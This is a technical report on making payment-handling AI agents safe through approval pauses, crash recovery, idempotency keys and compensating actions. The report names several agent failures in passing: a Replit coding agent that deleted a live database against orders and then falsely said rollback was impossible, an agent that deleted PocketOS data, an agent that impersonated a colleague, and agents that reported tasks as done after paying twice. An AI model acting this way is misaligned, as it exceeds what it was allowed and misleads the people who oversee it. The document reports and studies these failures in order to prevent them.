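Consume-once can also conflict with fork determinism. Suppose a second "yes" arrives for a pause that the manager has already answered. The software must do nothing if the message is an accidental repeat, but must pay again if the manager wants a second run. When the two messages look identical, no rule can be right in both cases. Software that pays with probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* for an accidental repeat and 1 − *p* for a deliberate one, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Khan's remedy is a field that marks deliberate repeats. A company can also avoid the problem by requiring a new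 approval for every further payment.

### What five frameworks promise and do

Khan tested five frameworks in July 2026, mainly with short scripts that used no language model, so the results depended on the frameworks' code. Khan used a separate ledger to count the effects.

| Framework | What its documentation says about completed work | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Saved results prevent it from running again | It didn't run again after a pause, but did after a crash |
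| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Restoring a checkpoint continues "without re-running completed work" | Completed steps ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait runs again, so it must be safe to repeat | It ran again as documented, but not in an alternative two-step design |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Users can interrupt and resume runs | After a crash in the middle of a step, it refused to resume |
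| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The application stores the saved data itself | Restoring the same data twice caused no further effects, but there was no approval pause to test |

These promises conflict, and a developer who moves an agent from one framework to another will see no warning of this in the code. A payment step that is safe after a pause in LangGraph could pay twice in LlamaIndex Workflows if the developer puts it before the wait.

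LangGraph's behaviour depends on why the run stopped. After a pause for approval, nodes that had already finished did not run again. Khan also simulated a crash just after LangGraph had saved a task's result. With all three storage systems Khan tried, LangGraph ran the task again on resuming, and the effect count rose from 1 to 2. Forcibly killing the process had the same result. Khan also killed the process after each of the five operations that saved a run's progress, and completed work ran again in all four cases where the run was unfinished.

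In all three frameworks that can pause a run for approval, the pause survived a crash during the wait, and the approved action took effect once after the answer. The danger for a payment agent therefore begins when the manager answers.

CrewAI's own data can look correct even when a step's effect has happened twice. In Khan's test, the first step caused an effect and added 1 to a counter, and the second step, which should have added 10, crashed. After restoring the checkpoint, CrewAI ran the first step again. The counter ended at the correct total of 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt it from its starting value, but the outside ledger showed that the first effect had happened twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice. Another CrewAI feature, `@persist`, also repeated the step but counted it twice, leaving the counter at 12. Its documentation gives no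 guarantee either way.

LangGraph also handled changed answers badly. Khan answered a pause with "true", went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangGraph saved the new answer but followed the old one. In live tests with two Claude models, changing the decision made the agent rerun the approved tool with the old value in all 80 runs. A manager who went back to correct a payment could therefore trigger a second payment of the original amount. LangChain announced in its release notes for version 1.1.0 that replays no longer reused old answers, but Khan found the fault in that version and in three later ones.

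### Several processes that answer one pause

LangGraph ignores a repeated answer that arrives after the run has finished. But when Khan had two processes with a shared database answer the same pause at once, the approved action took effect twice in all ten trials with SQLite as the database and in all ten with PostgreSQL. Neither process reported an error. A company that runs its agent on several servers could see the same fault if its network software resends a user's click.

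Khan then used between two and 16 processes, with random delays of up to 25 milliseconds. The 400 trials should have produced one effect each, but they produced 2,628 in total. In 36 of the 40 settings, every process caused the effect, and in the other four at least 93% did on average. With 16 simultaneous processes, each approval caused 16 effects in all ten trials on each database.

This happens because LangGraph runs the approved node while still saving the answer in the background. Until the node finishes, any other process that looks up the pause finds it still waiting. PostgreSQL could prevent this by checking the pause and marking it as used in one atomic step, but LangGraph doesn't use it that way.

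The risk therefore lasts about as long as the approved node runs. Khan measured this by having four processes answer the same pause at different times. The table shows the average number of effects per approval with SQLite. The correct number is 1.

| Running time of the node | No delay between answers | Delays up to 0.1 s | Up to 0.5 s | Up to 1 s | Up to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
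| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If a payment request takes two seconds, a second answer arriving within about that time can cause another payment. If the node first waits a minute for a language model, a second answer can also do so during that minute.

The fault also appeared across two machines. With a node that ran for five seconds, the effect happened twice in each of ten trials, even though the answers arrived up to 1.9 seconds apart. In an earlier set of ten trials with a two-second node, the more distant machine's answer always arrived too late, and LangGraph ignored it. Khan's rates therefore apply when answers overlap, and a company would have to measure how often its own do.

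When the processes gave different answers, each acted on its own answer, so one server could make a payment while another processed a rejection. LangGraph's saved data afterwards showed only one run, so the duplicate appeared only in the external ledger.

### A repair and an alternative

Khan wrote REMIT, an add-on for LangGraph. The first version refused the second process only when it tried to save its answer, after it had already caused the effect. The working version inserts a row for the pause into the shared database as soon as a process loads the parked run, and the database accepts only one such row. The process whose insert succeeds continues, and any other gets an error before it runs a node. With this version, the effect happened once per trial in all ten trials on each database and all ten with two machines.

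Users have to switch the check on because LangGraph loads a run in the same way whether a program is resuming it or only inspecting it. A dashboard that displays waiting approvals could therefore use them up unless its developer marks each look-up as an inspection. The check marks the approval as used before the payment happens, so a crash between the two can leave the supplier unpaid. Khan did not test network failures that cut the machines off from each other.

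A company could instead use a *durable execution* engine, which records the result of each step and reuses it after a crash. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* describes a refund agent that asks a manager to approve refunds for orders over $1,000. The agent emails the manager, waits, and rejects the refund if no answer arrives in time. The approval link in the sample code passes on the decision without checking who opened it, so a company would have to add that check.

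Khan tested DBOS 2.27.0 with a crash, a changed answer and a repeated answer, and it handled all three correctly. Answering the pause took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as with LangGraph's ordinary storage. The repeated answer arrived after the run had finished, so this test didn't cover two answers arriving at once. Payments made through DBOS still need an idempotency key, in case a crash comes after the payment but before DBOS records the result.

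### How far to rely on these results

*Resume Means Resume* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Khan. The repair is public as a Python package, but the test code is private until publication, so outsiders can't yet rerun the full set of tests. Khan repeated many of them on other machines, which is weaker evidence than a replication by someone else.

Other developers had already reported some of the faults, including LangGraph's handling of changed answers. LangChain warns in its documentation that a node that fails after causing an effect can repeat that effect when it runs again. The rates for several processes come only from Khan's tests. Results can also depend on the exact software installed. Khan withdrew one finding about CrewAI because it disappeared when the script ran with fixed package versions.

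Since the tests, LangGraph 1.2.20, released on 5 November, has added an optional strict mode that refuses stale answers and gives each pause within a task its own identifier (Releasebot, *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The strict mode may catch late repeats, but it may not stop two processes that answer at once, because neither answer is stale when it arrives. When an agent pauses separately for each tool call, LangChain 1.4.6 also rejects invalid answers before saving them. Neither set of release notes mentions Khan's paper or a fix for several processes answering the same pause.

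### A test plan

A team can run its own version of these tests in a few days. It needs a fake payment provider, running as a separate program, that records every payment in its own ledger and can delay its replies. The team should also log every time a run uses an approval. It should run the tests once without idempotency keys, to expose faults in the framework, and once with them, to check the system as it will work in practice.

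| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Crash during the wait | Kill the agent after it asks, restart it, then approve | One payment and one use of the approval |
| Crash before the effect | Kill the agent after the approval but before it sends the payment | No payment at the crash, then either one payment or a new request to the manager |
| Crash during the effect | Let the provider pay but hold back its reply, then kill the agent | One payment, and the agent reports the outcome as unknown until somebody checks |
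| Crash after the effect | Kill the agent once it has saved the confirmation but before the run ends | Still one payment after the restart |
| Same answer twice | Approve again after the run has finished | No further payment or use, and a message that explains why |
| Changed answer | Approve, let the payment finish, then return to the same pause and reject | No further payment, and a clear refusal of the new answer |
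| Two machines | Delay the provider by five seconds and approve from both machines within one second | One payment, one use, and an error on the other machine |
| Two machines that disagree | Approve on one and reject on the other at the same time | One recorded answer, and a payment only if that answer is "approve" |
| Crash after winning | Repeat the two-machine test and kill the machine that took the approval | At most one payment, and an alert if the supplier remains unpaid |

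Testers can use the ledger to confirm that each crash happened at the intended moment. In Khan's tests, the ledger contained no effects when the crash came before the effect, and one when the crash came just after the effect or after the framework had saved the result.

Ten trials without a duplicate are weak evidence that there is no race between machines. If the true rate of duplicates is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With ten trials, a duplicate rate of 26% would go unnoticed about 5% of the time. With 100 trials, a rate of about 3% would go unnoticed equally often. Delaying the provider's reply helps more than adding trials, because it makes the two answers overlap nearly every time.

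The team should pin the versions of all its software packages and repeat the tests after every upgrade. If the two-machine test fails, the team can temporarily put all answers for a run into one queue and wait for the run to finish before handling the next answer.

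## Finding out what happened and deciding what may still be done

A framework that passes all these tests can restart the invoice run without using an approval twice, but it still can't show the manager whether the $8,000 payment went out.

### Five steps after a failure

A person, or a program that the agent doesn't control, can work through a failed run as follows:

1. Stop any work that relies on the doubtful effect, such as telling suppliers that they have been paid or closing the month's accounts.
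2. Ask the systems that received the requests what they did, using the request identifiers in the logs.
3. Sort each effect into done, not done or unknown.
4. Compare what happened with what the manager approved, looking for extra effects as well as missing ones.
5. Decide for each remaining item whether to wait, look again, retry, move on to other items, undo something or hand the case to a person.

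The first step need not stop everything. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blanket stop can leave approved work unfinished even when that work is unrelated to the failure. The manager's failure clause is stricter because it also suspends the 15 unsent payments.

Sorting is harder than it looks, because the evidence for "not done" has to rule out the future as well as the past.

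| Group | Evidence needed | Among the 40 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The receiving system's record shows the effect, with the right target and amount | 24 confirmed payments |
| Not done | The request never left, or the receiving system confirms that it ended without effect and can't take effect later | 15 unsent payments |
| Unknown | Anything less | The $8,000 payment |

The check must also cover the action's whole effect. In the invoice-recording task that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested, an agent could leave a row in the database with required fields missing. A check for the row alone would count this as a success, so their check also compares the invoice number and the amount. It returns true, false or unknown, and their software resends the request only after "false". After "unknown", it waits and checks again. However, their published algorithm returns "failure" once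 it runs out of attempts, even if the last check returned "unknown". A company that copies it should add "unknown" as a third final status, or people will read "failure" as permission to pay again.

### Why the agent's account is not enough

The Replit incident of July 2025 also shows what can go wrong when a person relies on the agent for the second step. A coding agent wiped a live database against orders. When the user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands (Fortune, 2025).

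In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database had been destroyed. He then found that the rollback worked. *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, an article in the trade publication IT Brew, reports that Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, confirmed this. He said that the agent had "hallucinated" and that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before answering such questions.

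The agent was right that it had deleted the data but wrong about whether the data could be restored, and nothing in its messages would have helped Lemkin tell which claim was true. Trying Replit's restore function could settle the question. Replit now documents how to restore both of a user's databases, and it limits this to people who can already edit them because a restore changes live data. Testing the agent's claim this way therefore makes a new change, so anyone who tries it should read the documentation and get permission first.

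An agent's report of success can be just as misleading. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 test episodes ended with a duplicated effect. In 80% of them, the agent reported the task as completed and listed no operation as uncertain. Somebody can still use the agent's log to find the time, target and key of each request, and then look up the request at the provider.

### Comparing the result with the approval

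The fourth step requires a description of the approved result that software can compare with the actual one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch for this purpose. In their main example, an application approves a change to the status of invoice 4711. The approved outcome *A* is a list of the permitted changes, in which repeats count separately:

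*A* = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

The agent sends the right command, and the database reports success. But the database also contains a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data changes, and this one adds a notification. The actual outcome *E* is therefore

*E* = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid, insert notification for 4711}

Someone who looked up the invoice would find it correctly marked as paid and miss the notification. EffectMatch instead compares the two lists and returns one of three verdicts.

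| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | The record of changes is complete, and *E* = *A* | Only the invoice's status changed |
| DIVERGED | The record is complete, and *E* ≠ *A* | The database also added a notification |
| INDETERMINATE | The software can't establish that it saw every change | A payment provider's reply got lost, and later look-ups don't settle the matter |

For a database, EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction that it holds open. Extra triggers log every write to the covered tables, including writes that other triggers cause. In the example, the verdict is DIVERGED, so EffectMatch cancels both changes and saves the decision. A program that starts later reads this decision before doing any work that depends on the invoice.

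EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the first change, and the approval stays used after a crash. Zhang and colleagues treat a later retry or a compensating action as a new effect that needs new permission. A new worker may release further work only if it finds a saved record that the earlier step ended as approved.

This caution also holds up work that went well. In one test, Zhang and colleagues stopped the program just after it saved the business result but before it saved the verdict, five times for each of 18 tasks. The result was correct in all 90 runs, but the new workers never released further work, because they had no verdict to read and the software did not try to reconstruct it. A company that adopts this rule needs somebody to examine such cases, or finished work will wait indefinitely.

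A test of the comparison itself used 12 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The approved result for each task was worked out before the run, and four kinds of error were introduced. The table shows how many of 36 runs saved an incorrect result.

| Error | No outcome check | Discard the work if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing write | 36 | 36 | 0 |
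| Repeated write | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong value | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Extra field changed | 36 | 36 | 0 |

In the other 27 runs with a repeated write, the repetition did not change the result, and EffectMatch accepted them all. Discarding work after an error lost 12 results that matched the approval. All three methods saved the correct result in all 36 runs without an error. In a larger test of 206 tasks, EffectMatch again saved every correct result and no incorrect one. That test is weaker evidence because the reference results came from earlier clean runs of the same tasks, not an independent reading of the request.

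The perfect scores depend on two things a company would have to supply. Somebody must write down the approved result in advance, which the researchers did by hand for these tests. The software must also be able to detect every change, and with PostgreSQL it covers only a restricted set-up whose tables, triggers and functions an administrator has registered. Counting writes to each table isn't detailed enough, because the counts can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one name.

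Outside the company's own systems, EffectMatch can observe much less, and in most cases it can only check afterwards. In a test with the code-hosting service GitHub, EffectMatch detected a changed title in all 40 cases but did not establish who changed it. If it finds a wrong payment, it can stop work that depends on the payment but can't recover the money.

### When a retry is safe

*RetryBench* contains a compact rule for the decision to retry. Liu and colleagues let *a* be the proposed retry, *o* what the agent has observed, *c* what the provider guarantees, and *W*(*o*, *c*) every state of affairs consistent with both. Then

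AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀ *w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

A retry is justified if the provider guarantees that the retry can't cause a second effect. Without that guarantee, it is justified only if the agent can rule out that the first attempt took effect or still could. A retry that happens to turn out well is still unjustified if the agent had no way of knowing that it would.

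The usual way to ensure that a retry doesn't repeat the action is to send the original request's idempotency key again with the same details. A new key gives no protection, even if the first request had no key. Once the original key has expired, a retry is justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended and had no effect.

Leaving the choice of key to the agent is risky. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key and then added an invalid one to the prompt. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. The test used only four simple software tasks, but the program that sends the payments can easily avoid the problem by storing one key for each invoice and always using it.

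Without a key, the natural approach is to check whether the action went through before retrying it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through Venmo. In both, the first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven coworkers. In the other, it started again from the first coworker and paid him twice. This emptied the Venmo balance, so the last payment came from the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven requirements of the task's official evaluation, which did not detect the extra $200.

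Looking first worked because the payment was already visible. If the request is still on its way, a look-up can correctly return "absent" and the payment can still happen afterwards. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem for a request without a key, unless somebody knows how long a request can stay in flight. The argument compares two situations:

1. In the first, the original request never takes effect. An agent that always finishes its task must therefore send it again at some point, say within *T* = 5 minutes.
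2. In the second, the original takes effect after δ = 10 minutes, and look-ups lag by λ = 2 minutes.
3. For the first five minutes, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both situations. It therefore sends the request again in the second one too.
4. The original then arrives as well, and the supplier receives two payments.

The same happens whenever δ > *T* + λ. If the provider guarantees that every request takes effect within Δ or not at all, the company can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Otherwise, it needs a key, a final answer from the provider, or a person willing to accept the risk.

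### What the LIMBO benchmark found

Li's LIMBO sandbox records every effect in a ledger that the agents can't see, so it counts a double charge even if an agent later refunds it. The table shows how often agents duplicated an effect after different faults. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which didn't complete all the tests.

| What happened to the request | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
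| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server returned error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight after the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually checked before retrying, which protected them in the first case but not in the third, where their results ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check, and only a key sent with the first request can help.

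A look-up function can even increase duplication. When a service offered no way to check, the stronger models asked a simulated human operator for help in 87% of the episodes in which the request had taken effect, and they duplicated 13% of those effects. When a reliable look-up existed, they used it and trusted the answer, and the share duplicated rose to 28%. Similarly, with a software guard described as checking before every retry, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often after a request had been left in flight, and its duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

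Li also measured how well waiting works. For episodes in which a request was left in flight, the next table shows the share where every effect happened exactly once. The request took effect after either the fixed 90 seconds or the varying delay of up to two hours.

| Method | Fixed delay | Varying delay | Average length of an episode with a varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
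| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every request | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting therefore works well when the provider has a short, known limit, but is otherwise slow and unreliable. Using keys added almost no delay. Li found no duplicates in 432 retries that reused the original key. The remaining failures came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

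LIMBO's services are simulated, and Li chose the range of delays, so the percentages would be different for a real bank. Li added the tests of waiting and of keys for every request after registering the original plan, so they are exploratory. The duplicate rates may be lower than they would be in ordinary use, because every task included an instruction to do each thing exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% even for faults that a look-up could resolve.

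### Whether planning helps with recovery

After sorting the effects, an agent may have several permissible next steps, and their order can matter. Waiting on one payment whose outcome is uncertain may use up the time needed for another. Zhu and colleagues tested whether software that plans several steps ahead makes better choices than simple rules. They counted a *certified completion* only if the goal was met and the result was safe in every situation consistent with the evidence, taking into account any requests still due to arrive.

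The first part used no language model. Five programs handled the same 37 simulated cases. The planner completed 28, the same number as each of three simpler sets of rules, and a program that stopped immediately completed two. Compared with one of the rule sets, the planner saved four units of simulated fees out of 192 but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time instead of 0.14.

Each of the four programs reached the goal in 30 cases, but two of these were not certified. In one, the provider offered no way to look up the effect, so the program could not show that the task was finished. In the other, the effect happened after permission had expired, which made it a violation.

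The second part tested two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model handled 29 cases twice, once with the evidence and the possible actions, and once with the planner's recommendation for the next step as well. This gave 58 pairs of runs. A separate program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified completions, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
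| Actions the models proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals that the program blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The advice helped in 21 pairs and never turned a completion into a failure. Zhu and colleagues grouped the cases into 19 families. Results differed in eight of them, always in favour of the advice. If the advice had made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%.

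This is good evidence that the advice helped these two models in these cases. It does not show whether the planning itself mattered, because no model received advice from the simple rules. Those rules had tied with the planner in the first part, so their advice might have worked just as well. A list of permitted actions might also have been enough, given how many proposals the program had to block.

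The conditions were also unusually favourable to the planner. It had a complete list of the ways each provider might behave, including possible delays, which a company would rarely have. The researchers tested the system on the same families of cases they had used to develop it, and they did not test large models or real services. For a company with a payment agent, the results suggest that fixed recovery rules are a sensible starting point and that a small model should not have to work out the next step by itself.

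### When the old approval is enough

A retry can be safe without being authorised. An old approval covers a further step if it lists that step among its effects, its conditions still hold, it hasn't expired or been used, and its failure clause allows the step.

| Next step | Is the old approval enough? |
|---|---|
| Look up the status of a payment | Yes, because this has no effect |
| Repeat the same request with its original, valid key | Yes, unless the failure clause forbids it |
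| Retry without a valid key after proof that the first attempt ended without effect | Only if the failure clause provides for it |
| Retry without a valid key while the outcome is unknown | No, and the manager must hear about the risk of paying twice |
| Make a payment that the agent never started | Yes, if it hasn't expired, its conditions still hold and the failure clause allows it |
| Make a payment after the amount, account or another condition has changed | No |
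| Undo a completed payment | Only if the failure clause provides for it |

Sources disagree on the second row. Zhang and colleagues do not let an approval that has already been used authorise an automatic resend. *When AI Agents Commit* allows a program to repeat an identical request under its original identifier to recover the receipt. The latter view is more convincing where the provider reliably honours keys, because the repeated request can produce only the one payment the manager approved. Zhang and colleagues' stricter rule is safer where nobody has tested the provider's keys.

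In both designs, a timeout or a missing receipt does not make an approval available again. In *When AI Agents Commit*, the issuer may replace an approval only after verifying proof that the earlier attempt was abandoned and its reservation released. If that proof never comes, the payment may never go through, but nobody pays twice. A manager can still decide to risk a second payment, for example because a supplier is about to stop deliveries, but the record should describe this as a new decision to take that risk.

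A request that has already been sent can still take effect after its approval expires. Zhu and colleagues distinguish providers that check permission when they accept a request from those that check it when the effect commits. With the first kind, a payment accepted at 16:58 could go out at 17:20, even though the manager's permission ended at 17:00. The company can stop sending new requests at 17:00, but only the provider can stop the payment it has already accepted.

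### Finishing the forty invoices

The manager approved the batch at 14:05. Suppose the run stops at 14:20, with 24 payments confirmed, the $8,000 payment in doubt and 15 payments unsent. The company then proceeds as follows:

1. The payment program holds the 15 unsent payments, and the accounts department postpones its notices to suppliers.
2. An accountant asks the bank about the $8,000, quoting the request's identifier. The bank confirms that the payment never went out. The accountant also asks whether it could still go out later, and the bank confirms that the request has permanently failed.
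3. The accountant moves the $8,000 invoice from "unknown" to "not done". There are now 24 payments done and 16 not done.
4. The program compares the 16 with the approval and finds that the purchasing department blocked one supplier at 14:40. That supplier's $5,000 payment no longer meets the conditions.
5. This leaves 15 invoices worth $75,000, which is the $8,000 plus $72,000 for the unsent invoices, less $5,000 for the blocked supplier.

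Whether these 15 can proceed depends on the failure clause. The manager's clause suspends the unsent payments until the manager answers, and forbids a second attempt at the $8,000 without asking. The program therefore has to send the manager a request. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a handover include the original requests, the known effects, anything still unresolved, the remaining work and the permitted next steps. For this batch, it could read:

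> 24 payments totalling $120,000 went out. The $8,000 payment failed, and the bank confirms that it can't go out later. One supplier, owed $5,000, is now blocked and will not be paid. May I pay the 14 other unsent invoices, totalling $67,000, under your approval of 14:05? Do you also approve a new attempt at the $8,000 payment?

If the manager says yes to both at 15:30, the 14 payments go ahead under the old approval and the $8,000 payment under a new one. After 17:00, all 15 would need new approval. A different clause could have avoided the question by allowing one more attempt after the bank confirms a permanent failure and letting the unsent payments resume then.

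If the bank could not confirm whether the $8,000 payment had gone through, the manager could still release the other 14 payments. The company would then have paid either $187,000 or $195,000, and would still not know whether one invoice had been paid.

An agent that sees only the word "failed" might instead run the whole batch again. The table compares the results.

| What the company does | Further payments | Total paid | Paid twice | Paid to the blocked supplier |
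|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the 15 remaining invoices | $75,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reruns all 40 with the original keys, all still valid | $80,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Reruns all 40 without valid keys | $200,000 | $320,000 | $120,000 | $5,000 |

A blind rerun without valid keys pays 24 suppliers twice and brings the total to $320,000, which is $120,000 more than the manager approved. Valid keys prevent the duplicates and keep the total at the approved $200,000. But $5,000 of that has gone to a supplier the company had blocked, and checking only the total would not reveal this.

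## Undoing completed steps and recording the correction

The manager's failure clause let the 24 confirmed payments stand. Other approvals need the opposite instruction, as with the flight that is useless without its hotel. The company then has to undo the completed steps and keep a record of what the manager approved, what happened and what was recovered.

### Sagas

The standard method dates from 1987, when the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*. A saga is a long job split into steps. Each step commits separately, and each has a compensating action that can counteract it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to groups of AI agents and write a saga of *n* steps as

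*S* = *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Here *T*ᵢ is a step and *C*ᵢ is its compensating action. If every step succeeds, no compensating action runs. If step *j* fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps, starting with the most recent. Chang and Geng's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the train booking fails, the sequence is:

1. *T*₁ books the flight to Berlin.
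2. *T*₂ books the Berlin hotel.
3. *T*₃ tries to book the train to Cologne and fails.
4. *C*₂ cancels the hotel.
5. *C*₁ cancels the flight.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then places an order through it, it should cancel the order before closing the account. Payments to 40 suppliers don't depend on each other, so the company can recall them in any order or all at once.

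The scheme skips *C*₃ on the assumption that a failed step had no effect. But after a timeout, the traveller may still have a train ticket to cancel, so the company has to classify each step's outcome before it undoes anything.

### Why compensation is not rollback

Each step of a saga is visible as soon as it commits, unlike the changes in a database transaction, so other people may act on it before the compensating action runs. A hotel may have turned away another guest, or a supplier may have shipped goods because its $5,000 arrived. Cancelling the room or recalling the money does not reverse those decisions.

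A compensating action costs money and can go wrong. If a refund request times out, sending it again can refund the money twice, so the request needs its own idempotency key. The other party may also refuse.

An agent system can come close to a true rollback if one platform stores everything it changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe agents that repair cloud services without human intervention. STRATUS saves the state of the system, runs a repair of at most 20 commands, and then calculates a severity score:

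μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

The score is a weighted count of active alerts (*A*), broken service agreements (*V*) and unhealthy machines (*L*). STRATUS keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before, and otherwise restores the saved state. In one example, a repair installs a faulty software image and the score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. Undoing the repair returns the score to 15.

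The other agents see only 15 before and 15 after. Customers who used the service in between could still have run into the failure. The score also doesn't count damage that triggers no alert, such as a message to the wrong people. STRATUS's guarantee assumes that its undo restores the earlier state exactly, and Chen and colleagues concede that this remains difficult when an action involves outside systems. In their tests on two sets of cloud-repair problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents. They credit much of this improvement to the undo, which let the agent reverse a repair and try another.

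Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo the changes it has made to other systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. According to its annotations, returning the agent to its state before the first error would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", wrote to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

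### Finding the action that undoes a step

A saga needs a compensating action to undo each step. In SagaLLM, a language model pairs each booking with its cancellation while building the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for existing agents that can look for such pairs when a failure occurs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it.

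| System | When it looks for the undo | Where it finds it | What it does after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | While building the workflow | A language model | Runs the cancellations, then replans the affected part |
| STRATUS | Before each action | The saved state of whatever the action changes | Restores the saved states in reverse order |
| RAC | After a failure, unless a developer has named the undo beforehand | The developer's settings, the tool's description or a language model | Retries, tries another tool, then undoes everything |
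| POLAR | Before each action | Rules that a person wrote for each tool | Nothing, because it only decides whether an action may start |

The systems differ most when they find no way to undo an action. STRATUS refuses the action or replaces it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. RAC treats the action as having no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues explain that harmless commands, such as printing text, have no undo either, and an error each time would disrupt normal work. But this is dangerous for a tool that emails suppliers, because RAC would skip the email as if it had never been sent.

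POLAR scores an undo from 0 to 1. The score depends on the type of undo and on a weight *w*, which a human author gives each rule to reflect confidence in it.

| Type of undo | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reversal | *w* | Change a document's label back |
| Reversal under a condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Withdraw a payment order before the bank's cut-off time |
| Compensation at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Cancel a flight for a fee |
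| None, because the action uses something up | 0 | Redeem a voucher |
| None, because the effect goes outside | 0 | Email a supplier |

A sequence scores as low as its lowest-scoring step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*), and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. A flight booking with a weight of 0.95 scores 0.855 and may go ahead if the cancellation loss is 10%, but it scores 0.76 and is blocked if the loss is 20%. A sequence of nine reversible steps and one email scores 0. Using the minimum is sensible because an average would hide the email's low score.

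Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. On retail tasks, most did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A strict gate can therefore stop useful work. Kang and colleagues warn that task scores do not measure prevented harm, and that the gains may come from blocking more actions rather than from the search for an undo.

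A rule can also list an undo that no longer works. In April 2026, an agent deleted a storage volume belonging to the company PocketOS. The backups were on the same volume, so the deletion also removed the obvious way to reverse it. Accounts of the final recovery differ, so the case is better evidence about where to keep backups than about how much data such a deletion destroys.

The PocketOS incident was the reverse of the Replit incident, in which the agent said a rollback was impossible but the rollback worked. Before approving a deletion that relies on a backup, the approver should know where the backup is, whether the agent's credentials can delete it too, and when somebody last restored data from it. Even a backup on a separate volume is weak protection if the same access key can delete both volumes.

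### Running the compensations

RAC gives a detailed example of automatic undo. It logs each tool call as pending and later as completed or failed. After an error, it retries the call if the problem looks temporary, then requests an alternative tool from a language model. If that also fails, it undoes the completed calls in reverse order, finding for each one the compensating tool and the details that tool needs, such as the confirmation number from a flight booking. It then reports to the agent what it has undone, so the agent does not have to work out the recovery itself.

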